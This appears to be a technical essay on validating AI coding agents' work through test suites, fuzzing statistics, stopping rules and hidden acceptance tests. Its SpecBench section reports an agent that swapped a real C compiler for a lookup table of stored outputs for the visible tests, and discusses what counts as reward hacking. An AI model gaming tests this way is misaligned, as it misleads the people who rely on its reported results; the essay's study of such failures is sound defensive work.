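- Wrong Patch Detection Rate: WDR = (1/N) Σ w<sub>i</sub>
- Correct Patch Acceptance Rate: CAR = (1/N) Σ c<sub>i</sub>
- Joint Validation Rate: JVR = (1/N) × the number of tasks on which g<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> = c<sub>i</sub> = 1

WDR is the detection rate averaged over tasks. JVR counts only the tasks on which the suite judges every patch correctly. A run that crashes for outside reasons or gives unstable results counts as neither an acceptance nor a rejection, so a broken test isn't credited with rejecting wrong work.

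| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected (WDR) | Correct patches accepted (CAR) | Every verdict right (JVR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites caught more wrong patches than any other model's but accepted only half of the correct ones. They behaved as required on the original code and the reference patch in 59% of tasks, but judged every patch correctly in only 9%. Checking a test suite against one reference patch, as earlier benchmarks did, therefore misses most of its errors.

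JVR is a harsh measure because one mistake among more than a hundred patches fails the whole task. GPT-5.6 Sol's JVR lead over Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is also not statistically significant. A team judging one candidate at a time would learn more from the average rates of rejecting wrong patches and accepting correct ones. Opus 5 looks like the better tester on those averages, since it rejected only about 3 points fewer wrong patches than GPT-5.6 Sol and accepted 17 points more correct ones. Opus 4.8 would suit a team that minds rejecting good work more than letting some bad work through. The chance that an accepted patch is correct also depends on how often the agent submits wrong ones.

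The rates varied greatly with the source of the tasks. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites rejected 83% of wrong patches and accepted 79% of correct ones. On another, they rejected 97% and accepted 34%. A team therefore shouldn't assume that published rates apply to its own code.

One task concerned the web server Caddy, whose `default_bind` setting lists the network addresses that sites use by default. When the setting listed more than one address, Caddy failed to read its configuration and didn't start. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite correctly failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch. But it accepted a patch in the incorrect pool because it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do. It also rejected a patch in the correct pool because it required an error when `default_bind` is empty. Overall, on this task, the suite rejected 66.2% of the incorrect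 patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

The issue mentions neither the order of the addresses nor an empty setting. The demand for an error is an invented requirement, but the official tests may also include a requirement that isn't in the issue, in which case the "incorrect" patch was acceptable. The benchmark's labels all come from the official tests, so other tasks can have the same problem. Some patches labeled correct are probably wrong as well. If 15% of them were wrong and GPT-5.6 Sol's suites had rejected all of those, the suites would have accepted about 59% of the truly correct patches instead of 50%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the researchers had removed tasks with weak tests.

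The labels matter even more for the detection rate, because the incorrect pool contains only patches that the official tests already reject. An adversarial search is supposed to find the faults that fixed tests miss. Those faults are likely to be subtler, so the detection rate for them may be well below 88.57%. To measure that rate, a team would need incorrect patches that passed the fixed tests, such as those that only the SWE-ABS tests rejected.

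### Writing wrong programs to expose weak properties

Ordinary mutation tools make their changes without looking at the tests. PROBE, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, describe, has a language model write wrong programs aimed at one particular test:

1. A model reads a function's documentation and related code, and proposes a property, citing evidence for it.
2. It writes a Hypothesis test for the property and runs it on the real function.
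3. If the test passes, a second agent writes a wrong version of the function that it expects to pass the same test.
4. If the wrong version does pass, the property is too weak. The model strengthens it and returns to step 2, up to three times.

If a test for a sorting function checks only the order of the output, the wrong version might return 0, 1, 2 and so on, regardless of the input. The model would then add the property that the output must contain the same elements as the input.

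In general, if S is the set of correct behaviors and A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> are the sets that two valid properties accept, then

S ⊆ A<sub>1</sub> ∩ A<sub>2</sub> ⊆ A<sub>1</sub>.

Adding a valid property can rule out wrong behavior but never correct behavior. Each wrong program that passes is an example of wrong behavior that the properties still allow.

Tests written by a Qwen model with PROBE killed 78.0% of 695 mutants of Python library functions, compared with 68.2% when the same model wrote tests without PROBE. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 killed 70.8%, though on a restricted budget. In a separate comparison, removing the wrong programs from PROBE lowered its score by 7.5 to 11.6 points, depending on the model, so the wrong programs account for much of the gain.

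Stronger properties could also reject more correct work, so three reviewers checked 20 tests from each of several systems. They judged 19 of PROBE's tests valid, compared with all 20 of Claude Code's and 13 from DeepSeek V3.2 alone. PROBE's one invalid test involved a SymPy function documented as returning "<" if a < b. Based on that description, the test required a lower power of x to always count as smaller than a higher one, but the function compares broad classes of growth and may treat the two as equal.

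PROBE also found real bugs in widely used Python libraries. Li and colleagues reported 56, and developers have confirmed 45 and fixed 32. In one, SymPy should have returned the identity element when it added a point on an elliptic curve to its inverse, but it didn't.

In acceptance testing, a team can try the method before any correct solution exists, since a wrong program that passes is enough to reveal a weak property. But someone has to confirm that the program is wrong. In PROBE, a language model makes that judgment, and if it mistakes an unusual correct program for a wrong one, the strengthened property will reject correct work.

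## How much confidence a clean search gives, and when to stop

The easiest search to analyze is one that draws its inputs at random, each independently of the others. If a fault shows on a share p of the inputs that the generator produces, one input misses it with probability 1 − p, and n inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

Candidate A fails on about one in three pairs of uniformly drawn intervals, so its chance of passing ten pairs is (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or 1.7%. Candidate B fails on about 3 pairs in 10 billion, so its chance of passing a million pairs is 99.97%.

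The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the clean result. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *MC^2* (2022) notes that earlier work on fuzzing had used it. After 100 clean inputs the bound is 3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean inputs.

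If the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The probability that this candidate's rate is below the bound also depends on how often the agent submits wrong work, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

### Which inputs the bound covers

The bound holds only for the distribution that the generator samples. Candidate B would almost certainly pass three million uniform pairs, and the tester could rightly conclude that it fails on fewer than one such pair in a million. But if a booking system uses 2,147,483,647 to mean "no end date" and one booking in ten is open-ended, Candidate B would fail often in that system.

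Adversarial tests can also overstate how often users would see a failure. The generator that picks the largest integer 5% of the time exposes candidate B about once in 15 inputs, but users might see wrong answers less often. To measure the failure rate in use, a team has to sample inputs from real use, for example by replaying traffic, and count those runs separately.

The rule of three doesn't apply to inputs that a language model has chosen. If a model tries 20 attacks and none breaks the work, the rule gives 3/20, or 15%, but that isn't a bound on any failure rate because the attacks weren't drawn at random. In that case, the evidence comes from how often the same model breaks candidates already known to be wrong.

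### Very low failure rates

For ordinary software, it is practical to run enough tests to support a low estimate of the failure rate. If a program will merge 1,000 lists a day and handles three million test inputs from realistic data without a failure, its estimated failure rate is below about one in 1,000 days. A computer can run three million short tests quickly.

Aircraft controls and similar systems have to meet much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to about 114 years.

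A team could also try to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second, because each successive bug causes failures less often than the one before.

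Faster testing helps only when the program rarely runs. By their calculation, a system that receives one input a month could meet the same target after 16 days of tests lasting a tenth of a second each. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recognizes that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. If an agent's work must be that reliable, a clean search can be only a small part of the case for accepting it.

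### How often accepted work is wrong

Someone who accepts a candidate usually wants to know the probability that it is wrong. Let w be the share of submitted candidates that are wrong, d the tester's detection rate, and a the share of correct candidates that it accepts. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is

w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)a].

Yu and colleagues rejected one in five passing patches, so this example sets w at 20%. In *SWEPatchTest*, GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites detected 88.57% of wrong patches and accepted 50.20% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, they would accept about 23 of the 200 wrong ones and 402 of the 800 correct ones, so 5.4% of the accepted work would be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8's suites detected 74.12% of wrong patches and accepted 76.47% of correct ones. They would accept about 52 wrong candidates and 612 correct ones, so 7.8% of the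 accepted work would be wrong.

The agent's own error rate makes a bigger difference than the choice between these two testers:

| Share of candidates that are wrong | Wrong after GPT-5.6 Sol's tests | Wrong after Claude Opus 4.8's tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 18.5% | 25.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a lower error rate, but its suites would reject more correct candidates than Opus 4.8's. At w = 20%, they would reject about 398 correct candidates and 177 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of their rejections would be mistakes. Opus 4.8's suites would reject 188 correct candidates and 148 wrong ones.

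All these figures assume that the measured rates carry over to the new work, which may not be true even between similar tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol's rates from one source of *SWEPatchTest* tasks, the 5.4% becomes 5.2%, and with its rates from another it becomes 2.3%. The 88.57% is also probably too high for patches that have already passed fixed tests, like those behind the 20%. If GPT-5.6 Sol's suites caught only half of these wrong patches, they would accept wrong and correct patches at nearly the same rate. The search would reject about half of all candidates, and about 20% of the accepted work would still be wrong.

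Average rates can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that language models' accuracy as judges varies with task difficulty, and that ignoring this biases forecasts. If the tester misses errors most often on the tasks that produce the most wrong candidates, a larger share of the accepted work is wrong than the formula gives.

A tester that misses a fault once tends to miss it again, so a second run helps less than it would if the tester's mistakes were independent from one run to the next. With independent mistakes, requiring two clean results from GPT-5.6 Sol's suites would reduce the 5.4% to 1.3%. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

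Taking a majority vote among judges can lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose each judge accepts any given correct answer 90% of the time. Most wrong answers fool nobody, but three in ten are plausible enough to fool each judge 80% of the time. One judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 24% of the wrong ones. A majority of three accepts 97.2% and 26.9%. The vote raises wrong acceptances by 12% and correct ones by only 8%, so precision falls. Iyengar proves that when there are many candidates to choose from, which of these relative increases is larger determines whether voting lowers precision. The judges' votes lowered it on the math problems, but not on a set of science questions.

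### Choosing among many candidates

Agents can produce candidates easily, so a team may keep asking for new ones until one passes. Each wrong candidate tested raises the chance of accepting a wrong one. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites miss 11.43% of wrong patches. At that rate, the probability that at least one of 20 independent wrong candidates passes is 1 − 0.8857<sup>20</sup>, or 91%. With six candidates, the probability is already above 50%.

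Iyengar gives an exact formula for what happens when the candidates are a mixture. Each one is correct with probability p, and the team picks at random among those the tester accepts. With a = τp as the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, where τ is the acceptance rate for correct work, and s as the chance that it is accepted at all, the probability of ending up with a correct candidate after N tries is

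S<sub>N</sub> = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. No number of extra candidates can raise it further. With GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, the formula gives:

| Candidates tried | Task the agent gets right 80% of the time | Task the agent gets right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.2% | 5.0% |
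| 5 | 88.6% | 18.5% |
| 20 | 94.6% | 31.6% |
| No limit | 94.6% | 32.8% |

On the easier task, trying several candidates makes up for a tester that rejects half of the correct work. On the harder task, trying 20 candidates ends with correct work being accepted 32% of the time and incorrect work being accepted 65% of the time.

A team often can't tell in advance whether a task is hard, but repeated rejections suggest that it is. A clean result after several rejections is therefore much weaker evidence than the same result from the same tester on the first try. Suppose half of the team's tasks are hard. If the first candidate passes, it has a 22% chance of being wrong. If the first five fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has a 49% chance of being wrong.

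Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval. They drew up to 200 programs per task, accepted the first that passed the benchmark's original tests, and used the much larger extended test suite to judge whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points. Even ignoring computing time, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer when wrong programs were penalized. When the penalty exceeded 1 point, the best number for some weak models was zero.

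Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, no amount of resampling will make the weak model as accurate. Paying for a better agent can therefore be worth more than paying for more attempts. The models in the study are old, but this argument doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

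A better selection rule helps only if the tests distinguish correct candidates from incorrect ones. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), 80.3% of the tasks in one benchmark had a correct program among 500 candidates. CodeT, a selection rule that uses model-written tests, picked a correct program for 54.7% of tasks. The best possible use of the same test results would have reached 61.7%. The remaining gap of 18.6 points exists because correct and incorrect programs behaved too similarly on the tests for any rule to separate them.

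A team that still wants many candidates can search each one harder. To keep the chance that any of 20 wrong candidates passes below 5%, the tester's chance of missing each one must be at most about 0.26%. With random inputs, this takes only about 6/p inputs per candidate instead of 3/p, so doubling the search is enough. But this works only for faults that the generator can reach.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has not reached

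A long fuzzing run that finds no crash still shows how often the fuzzer is reaching new behavior. A statistical method from the Second World War can use that rate to estimate how much behavior remains unreached.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good were trying to break German naval messages, whose keys included three-letter codes from a book. They wanted the probability that the next message would use a code they hadn't seen. Their estimate was

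f<sub>1</sub>/n,

where n is the number of messages so far and f<sub>1</sub> is the number of codes that have appeared exactly once. Codes seen once are rare, so the chance of meeting one of them again is a good guide to the chance of meeting something rarer. In a simulation in The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, 802 codes had appeared once after 2,000 messages, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new code.

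Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the idea to fuzzing, with inputs in place of messages and branches or paths in place of codes. If 10,000 inputs have run and five branches have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input reaches a new branch is 5/10,000, or 1 in 2,000. Böhme uses this estimate as an upper bound on the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals an undiscovered bug. Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this risk in security terms, as the chance that an attacker with a similar fuzzer and no more resources finds a vulnerability that the tester missed. A certification body could set different limits for different levels of acceptable risk.

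The reasoning rests on two inequalities:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate.

The discovery probability is the chance that the next input does anything new, and the coverage rate is the expected number of new branches it reaches. The first inequality holds only if a new bug counts as something new. A fuzzer that counts only branches can't detect a fault that needs a new combination of branches it has already reached, like the libxslt bug that Project Zero described.

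The Good-Turing formula estimates the coverage rate, which can greatly overstate the other two. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a new part of the program and reaches about 1,000 new branches at once. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although no probability can exceed 1. The paper instead counts the inputs that reached at least one branch no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did so, which gives an estimate of 0.03.

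The Good-Turing estimate and the corrected estimate were both tested on random fuzzing of eight programs. For the database SQLite, the discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. A tester relying on Good-Turing would have stopped after 356 minutes, and one using the corrected estimate after 7. In four other programs with known bugs, the corrected estimate was still roughly 40 to 350 times higher than the true residual risk. These errors waste machine time, but they don't make the program look safer than it is.

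Coverage-guided fuzzing can cause the opposite error. The formula assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but the fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it saves a useful input. If a program checks for four particular bytes, a random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. Once the fuzzer has saved a file with three of the bytes right, each random one-byte change to that file has about one chance in 1,000 of passing. Data from the early inputs are therefore almost useless for estimating the later risk.

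Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for random fuzzing substantially understate the risk in coverage-guided runs. An engineer who trusted those estimates might need to fuzz orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

Correcting for the bias is still difficult. One adjusted estimator that Lee and Böhme tested was too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. Another, which keeps separate counts for each saved input, was usually too high, by a factor of about 30 on average even in their improved version. A team that uses such estimates to decide when to stop a search should choose an estimator that tends to be too high.

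A simpler policy is to watch the rate of new coverage directly. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when a fuzzer reaches fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. This rule shows when further fuzzing has become unproductive, but it doesn't quantify the remaining risk.

### Combining evidence during a search

Testers like to look at the results so far before deciding whether to continue. With ordinary significance tests, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first favorable result raises the error rate above the stated one. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim under test, the null hypothesis, is true. It works like the payoff from a fair one-dollar bet against that claim. If the claim is true, a gambler who keeps reinvesting the winnings has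 at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. So the tester can reject the claim at the 5% level as soon as the product of the e-values reaches 20.

In a search, the claim to reject might be that the candidate fails on at least 1% of inputs. Each clean input multiplies the e-value by 1/0.99, and a failure sets it to zero. The e-value passes 20 after 299 clean inputs, about the same number the rule of three gives. E-values therefore add little when one failure is enough to reject a candidate.

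They are more useful when the specification allows occasional failures, as one for a photo-labeling program might. Suppose it allows a failure rate below 1%, and the team expects a good candidate to fail on 0.1% of inputs. Each success multiplies the total by 0.999/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or one-tenth. A candidate with no failures passes after about 330 inputs, and each failure means roughly 250 more inputs are needed. The tester can check the total after each input without affecting the error rate.

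A tester may also change generators during the search, as long as each choice depends only on earlier results. But if the tester multiplies the totals from several generators together, rejecting the claim shows only that the failure rate is below 1% for at least one of them. Keeping a separate total for each generator avoids this.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used e-values in POPPER, a system in which language-model agents test scientific hypotheses. For a hypothesis such as "this gene regulates that protein", the null hypothesis is that no such relationship exists. One agent proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is, and another analyzes data to test it and reports a p-value. The system converts the p-value into an e-value with the formula

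e = κp<sup>κ−1</sup>,

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. It multiplies the results and rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate.

In one example, α was 0.1, so the product had to reach 10. The first test had a p-value of 1 and halved the product to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but the published values imply that it also halved the product. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78.

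The guarantee depends on three assumptions. Each smaller claim must follow from the main null hypothesis. Each e-value must be valid given the results so far, so the agent that designs the tests sees the names of tables and columns but none of the data in them. And the decision to stop can use only evidence already collected.

With α at 0.1, POPPER wrongly rejected 8% to 10% of true null hypotheses on three datasets, while an older way of combining p-values wrongly rejected 17% to 31%. POPPER detected 58% to 64% of real effects. Without a model that checked whether each test was relevant, its false rejection rate rose to between 13% and 34%. With a weaker language model, the rate reached 78% on one dataset. The most common causes of failure were misread p-values and ineffective tests. A software tester has the same weakness, because the statistics can't correct for an oracle that checks the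 wrong thing.

### A stopping rule

Searching longer makes sense as long as the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let q be the probability that the candidate is still wrong, d the chance that another hour of testing would expose the fault if there is one, H the harm from accepting a wrong candidate, and c the cost of the hour. The team should continue while

q × d × H > c.

It can estimate d by running the tester on candidates already known to be wrong. In this invented example, 20% of new candidates are wrong, a wrong acceptance costs $5,000, and an hour of testing costs $30, including the time people spend checking reported failures. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume those checks prevent every false rejection.

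| Hour | New faults exposed in 100 known wrong candidates | Chance of exposing a fault in a new candidate that has passed so far | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12% | $600 |
| 2 | 15 | 3.4% | $170 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.2% | $59 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.24% | $12 |

The team should stop after three hours. If a wrong acceptance cost $50,000, the fourth hour would be worth $119 and the team should keep searching. Since the numbers come from known candidates, the team can set the budget before it sees the new candidate.

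Reaching the end of the budget doesn't settle whether to accept. After three clean hours, one wrong candidate remains for every 20 correct ones. Accepting is worthwhile only if correct work brings a benefit of more than one-twentieth of the harm, or $250 in this example. A complete rule could look like this:

1. Before the search, estimate the benefit of correct work, the harm from wrong work and the cost of testing.
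2. Use known wrong candidates to find the point at which another hour costs more than it saves, and make that the budget. If some generator samples realistic inputs, run at least 3/p of them, where p is the highest failure rate that users could accept.
3. Limit the number of candidates per task, and search each one harder if there will be several.
4. Reject a candidate at its first confirmed failure.
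5. If a fuzzer is still reaching new code faster than a limit set in advance, keep it running past the budget until the rate drops below that limit.
6. After a clean search, accept the candidate if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. If it doesn't, get a different kind of evidence, such as a human review or a proof, because more hours of the same search would cost more than they save.

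## Separating the acceptance test from the agent

A detection rate measured on past candidates holds for a new one only if the agent hasn't shaped its work to fit the test. That depends on who runs the test and how much of it the agent can see. Trusting the agent's own tests would take the least extra work, since most agents already write some as they code.

### What agents do when told to test

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol implement Zstd, a compression format, from its published standard. The agents never saw the tests used to grade their work. Luu compared 26 conditions, one with no advice about testing and the others with a short instruction such as "Use property-based testing" or "Use test-driven development", which means writing each test before the code it checks. Four more conditions supplied longer instruction files, called skills.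 Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a higher setting.

Naming a testing technique in the instructions seldom helped. Agents with no testing instruction scored higher than those in 21 of the other 29 conditions. The joke instruction "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no instruction, which Luu attributes to chance. Luu also warns against ranking the techniques by these scores. The tests themselves are more informative, because they show that agents mostly used each technique superficially.

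For example, agents often got the order of a bit stream backward and then tested their code on a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. Another Zstd feature uses four streams, and many tests made all four identical, so a program that mixed them up would still pass. A similar test for the interval task would merge [1,3] with another [1,3], which candidate A handles correctly.

None of the agents told to use differential testing wrote two complete implementations. They compared something in 135 of 160 runs, but the comparison was usually trivial, and where it might have exposed a bug, they tended to write the same bug into both sides. Agents told to fuzz mostly sent random bytes, which the program rejected immediately. Only 10 of 160 generated random inputs with a valid structure, and half of those 10 found real bugs.

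A short skill that Luu wrote in a couple of minutes scored highest. Its instructions were to list the areas likely to contain subtle bugs, then derive the risky results again without looking at the code. The agents were good at listing risky areas but almost never rederived the results with a fresh context. One agent correctly flagged the stream order as risky, derived it again and audited its code, but then tested it on a palindrome, which can't reveal a reversed order.

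At the higher effort setting, agents could generally get their own tests to pass, but only about 77% of their programs passed all the hidden tests. Someone who accepted work whenever the agent's tests passed would have accepted many wrong programs.

### The same experiment with a stronger model

Luu repeated the experiment with a newer model in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*. At medium effort, over 99% of the Zstd programs passed every hidden test, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average cost fell from $3.50 to $1. Astra also used the techniques better. When told to fuzz, it generated structured inputs and found non-trivial bugs, but the Zstd task had become too easy for the results to show whether this improved the final programs.

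A harder task was to reimplement Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. This time the agents could see some of the tests, and Luu scored the results on held-out tests. No condition reached a perfect score, even after an average of about 14 rounds of work. Many techniques now did better than no instruction. Several property-based testing libraries finally led agents to write useful tests, while test-driven development did poorly again.

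These results are much less certain than the ones for Zstd. Luu ran each condition only 25 times, which still cost about $90,000 at list prices. The 25 runs without an instruction may have been unlucky, and a trivial change in wording can alter an agent's results. So many techniques did better than no instruction that some of them plausibly help, but the data can't show which.

It is therefore worth asking a current agent to test its work thoroughly before submitting it. This should lower the share of wrong candidates, and that share matters more than small differences between testers. But an agent that has misread the specification can still repeat the mistake in its tests, and only an outside test showed how good Astra's programs were.

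### Who should run the acceptance test

Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. In Anthropic's internal tests on generating structured files, a separate grader raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary prompting loop. Osmani also recommends property-based testing libraries because they supply edge cases that don't share the bias of the agent that wrote the code. That is true only if the agent doesn't also choose the properties. In Luu's first experiment, 63 of the 160 agents using the QuickCheck library checked just one property.

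Using a second agent doesn't always help, either. When Luu told agents to audit their code, 42 of them delegated the audit to a separate agent, and their programs scored worse than the rest. They may have delegated because their programs already had problems, so this doesn't show that separate audits do harm.

Separation also has a drawback. Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, points out that an outside tester rarely understands a system as well as its maintainer. After filing more than 500 bug reports in a month, Keles wondered whether bugs that billions of people had never hit were that important. A team can reduce this problem by having the maintainer approve the properties while the tester chooses the inputs.

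*TDD inside the agent loop* (Böckeler, 2026) lists two ways to divide the work in test-driven development. A human can define the test scenarios, or an agent can write a failing test that a human reviews. Either could supply the visible tests for a task. For the acceptance test, it is reasonable to show the agent every requirement but none of the test inputs. Hiding a requirement leads to false rejections, as it did in SWE-bench, and an agent that sees the inputs can write code specifically for them.

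### How visible tests become a target

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well success on visible tests carries over to hidden ones. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined those features. In a database task, the visible tests checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test required all three in one query. Agents were told in the specification that users would combine features this way, and the reference solution passed both sets of tests.

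The main measure is the gap

Δ = s<sub>val</sub> − s<sub>test</sub>,

where s<sub>val</sub> is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s<sub>test</sub> is the share of held-out tests. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their held-out scores varied widely. Weaker models had larger gaps.

The gap also grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length is still a crude predictor, because the trend accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

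Letting the agents work longer didn't reliably close the gap. Each agent ran inside a search program that repeatedly prompted it for improvements, and some of these programs kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. On the task of writing a C compiler, one search produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search then replaced it with a program that was mostly a 2,900-line lookup table. The agent had built the table by running the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and storing their outputs. When an input matched an entry in the table, the program produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones.

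Zhao and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by showing the agent more tests, including some that combine features, and got mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, grew by 25 points in the compiler task, and barely moved in several others. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points.

For an acceptance decision, the held-out score matters more than the gap. A program that does nothing fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero. The genuine compiler had a gap of only 10 points, but it failed more than half of the held-out tests.

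### Is a failure to combine features reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap as reward hacking. The lookup table clearly qualifies, but it was rare. A more typical database program had separate code for each feature, and these parts couldn't share information about columns. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

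The same term arguably fits both. The specification given to the agents required features to work together, but the agents kept improving whatever the visible tests rewarded. The visible score was misleading in both programs, regardless of the agent's intent.

But ordinary mistakes also produce a gap. Candidate A passes all five visible interval tests and would fail a held-out test with nested intervals, yet nobody would call that cheating. Combining features is also harder than implementing them one by one, so an honest programmer of limited skill would show a gap too. This would explain why weaker models and longer programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues write that the database failure was not deliberate and that some combinations seem to be "genuinely difficult to implement".

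Giving some agents the specification without any visible tests could separate the explanations. If their programs combined features just as badly, the visible tests would not be the cause. The study can't settle the question because all its settings included visible tests. Until someone runs that comparison, it seems better to reserve "reward hacking" for code that makes sense only as a way to pass particular tests, such as the lookup table, and to call the rest incomplete work.

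Both kinds of candidate should fail the acceptance test, but they call for different responses. Incomplete work can go back to the agent with a counterexample. After finding a lookup table, a team should also check the agent's earlier submissions and ask why the visible tests rewarded it.

### A compiler that accepts invalid programs

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with human guidance. The 186,000-line compiler passed the whole GCC torture test suite, more than 900 C programs that developers use to check production compilers. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests.

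Nearly all the additional failures occurred because the compiler did not report errors that the C language requires compilers to report. The held-out tests included 61 that checked for these reports. The compiler accepted many invalid programs, including one that called a two-parameter function with three arguments and one that used `break` outside a loop. The torture suite had never exposed this because it checks only that valid programs run correctly.

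The 83.3% figure overstates how well the compiler does on unseen tests, because 150 of the held-out tests came from the torture suite that had guided its development. Tests that an agent has already worked against are not held out, even if they are new to the person running them. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

In this failure, which didn't involve combining features, the human supervisors overlooked the same behavior that the test suite left out, so hiding half of the suite from the agent wouldn't have helped. The acceptance test has to cover kinds of behavior that the visible tests don't, and a good way to find them is to list every requirement in the specification that no visible test checks.

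### When a rejected candidate comes back

An agent whose work is rejected usually submits a new version. It needs to know what went wrong, but each detail it learns about the failure also makes it easier to fit the next version to the test.

Suppose candidate A's agent learns that its program fails on [1,10], [2,3]. It could add a line that checks for this exact input and returns [1,10], or it could make an honest but incomplete repair, such as comparing the current interval's end with the previous interval's. The repaired version handles every list of two intervals correctly, but given [1,10], [2,3], [4,5] it returns [1,5]. Both versions pass the counterexample the agent received, but a fresh search that includes longer lists can expose both.

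A procedure for resubmissions could work like this:

1. The agent submits a fixed copy of its work, which the tester runs where the agent can't change the tests.
2. The tester runs the visible tests and a new search, with new random inputs each round.
3. If the search finds a failure, the tester confirms it, shrinks the input, and returns one counterexample with the requirement that it violates. The counterexample joins the visible tests.
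4. The agent repairs the work or disputes the counterexample.
5. If the search finds nothing, the tester runs a reserve of tests that the agent has never seen. The agent learns only whether its work passed.
6. After a set number of failed attempts, the team stops and gives the task to a person or a new agent.

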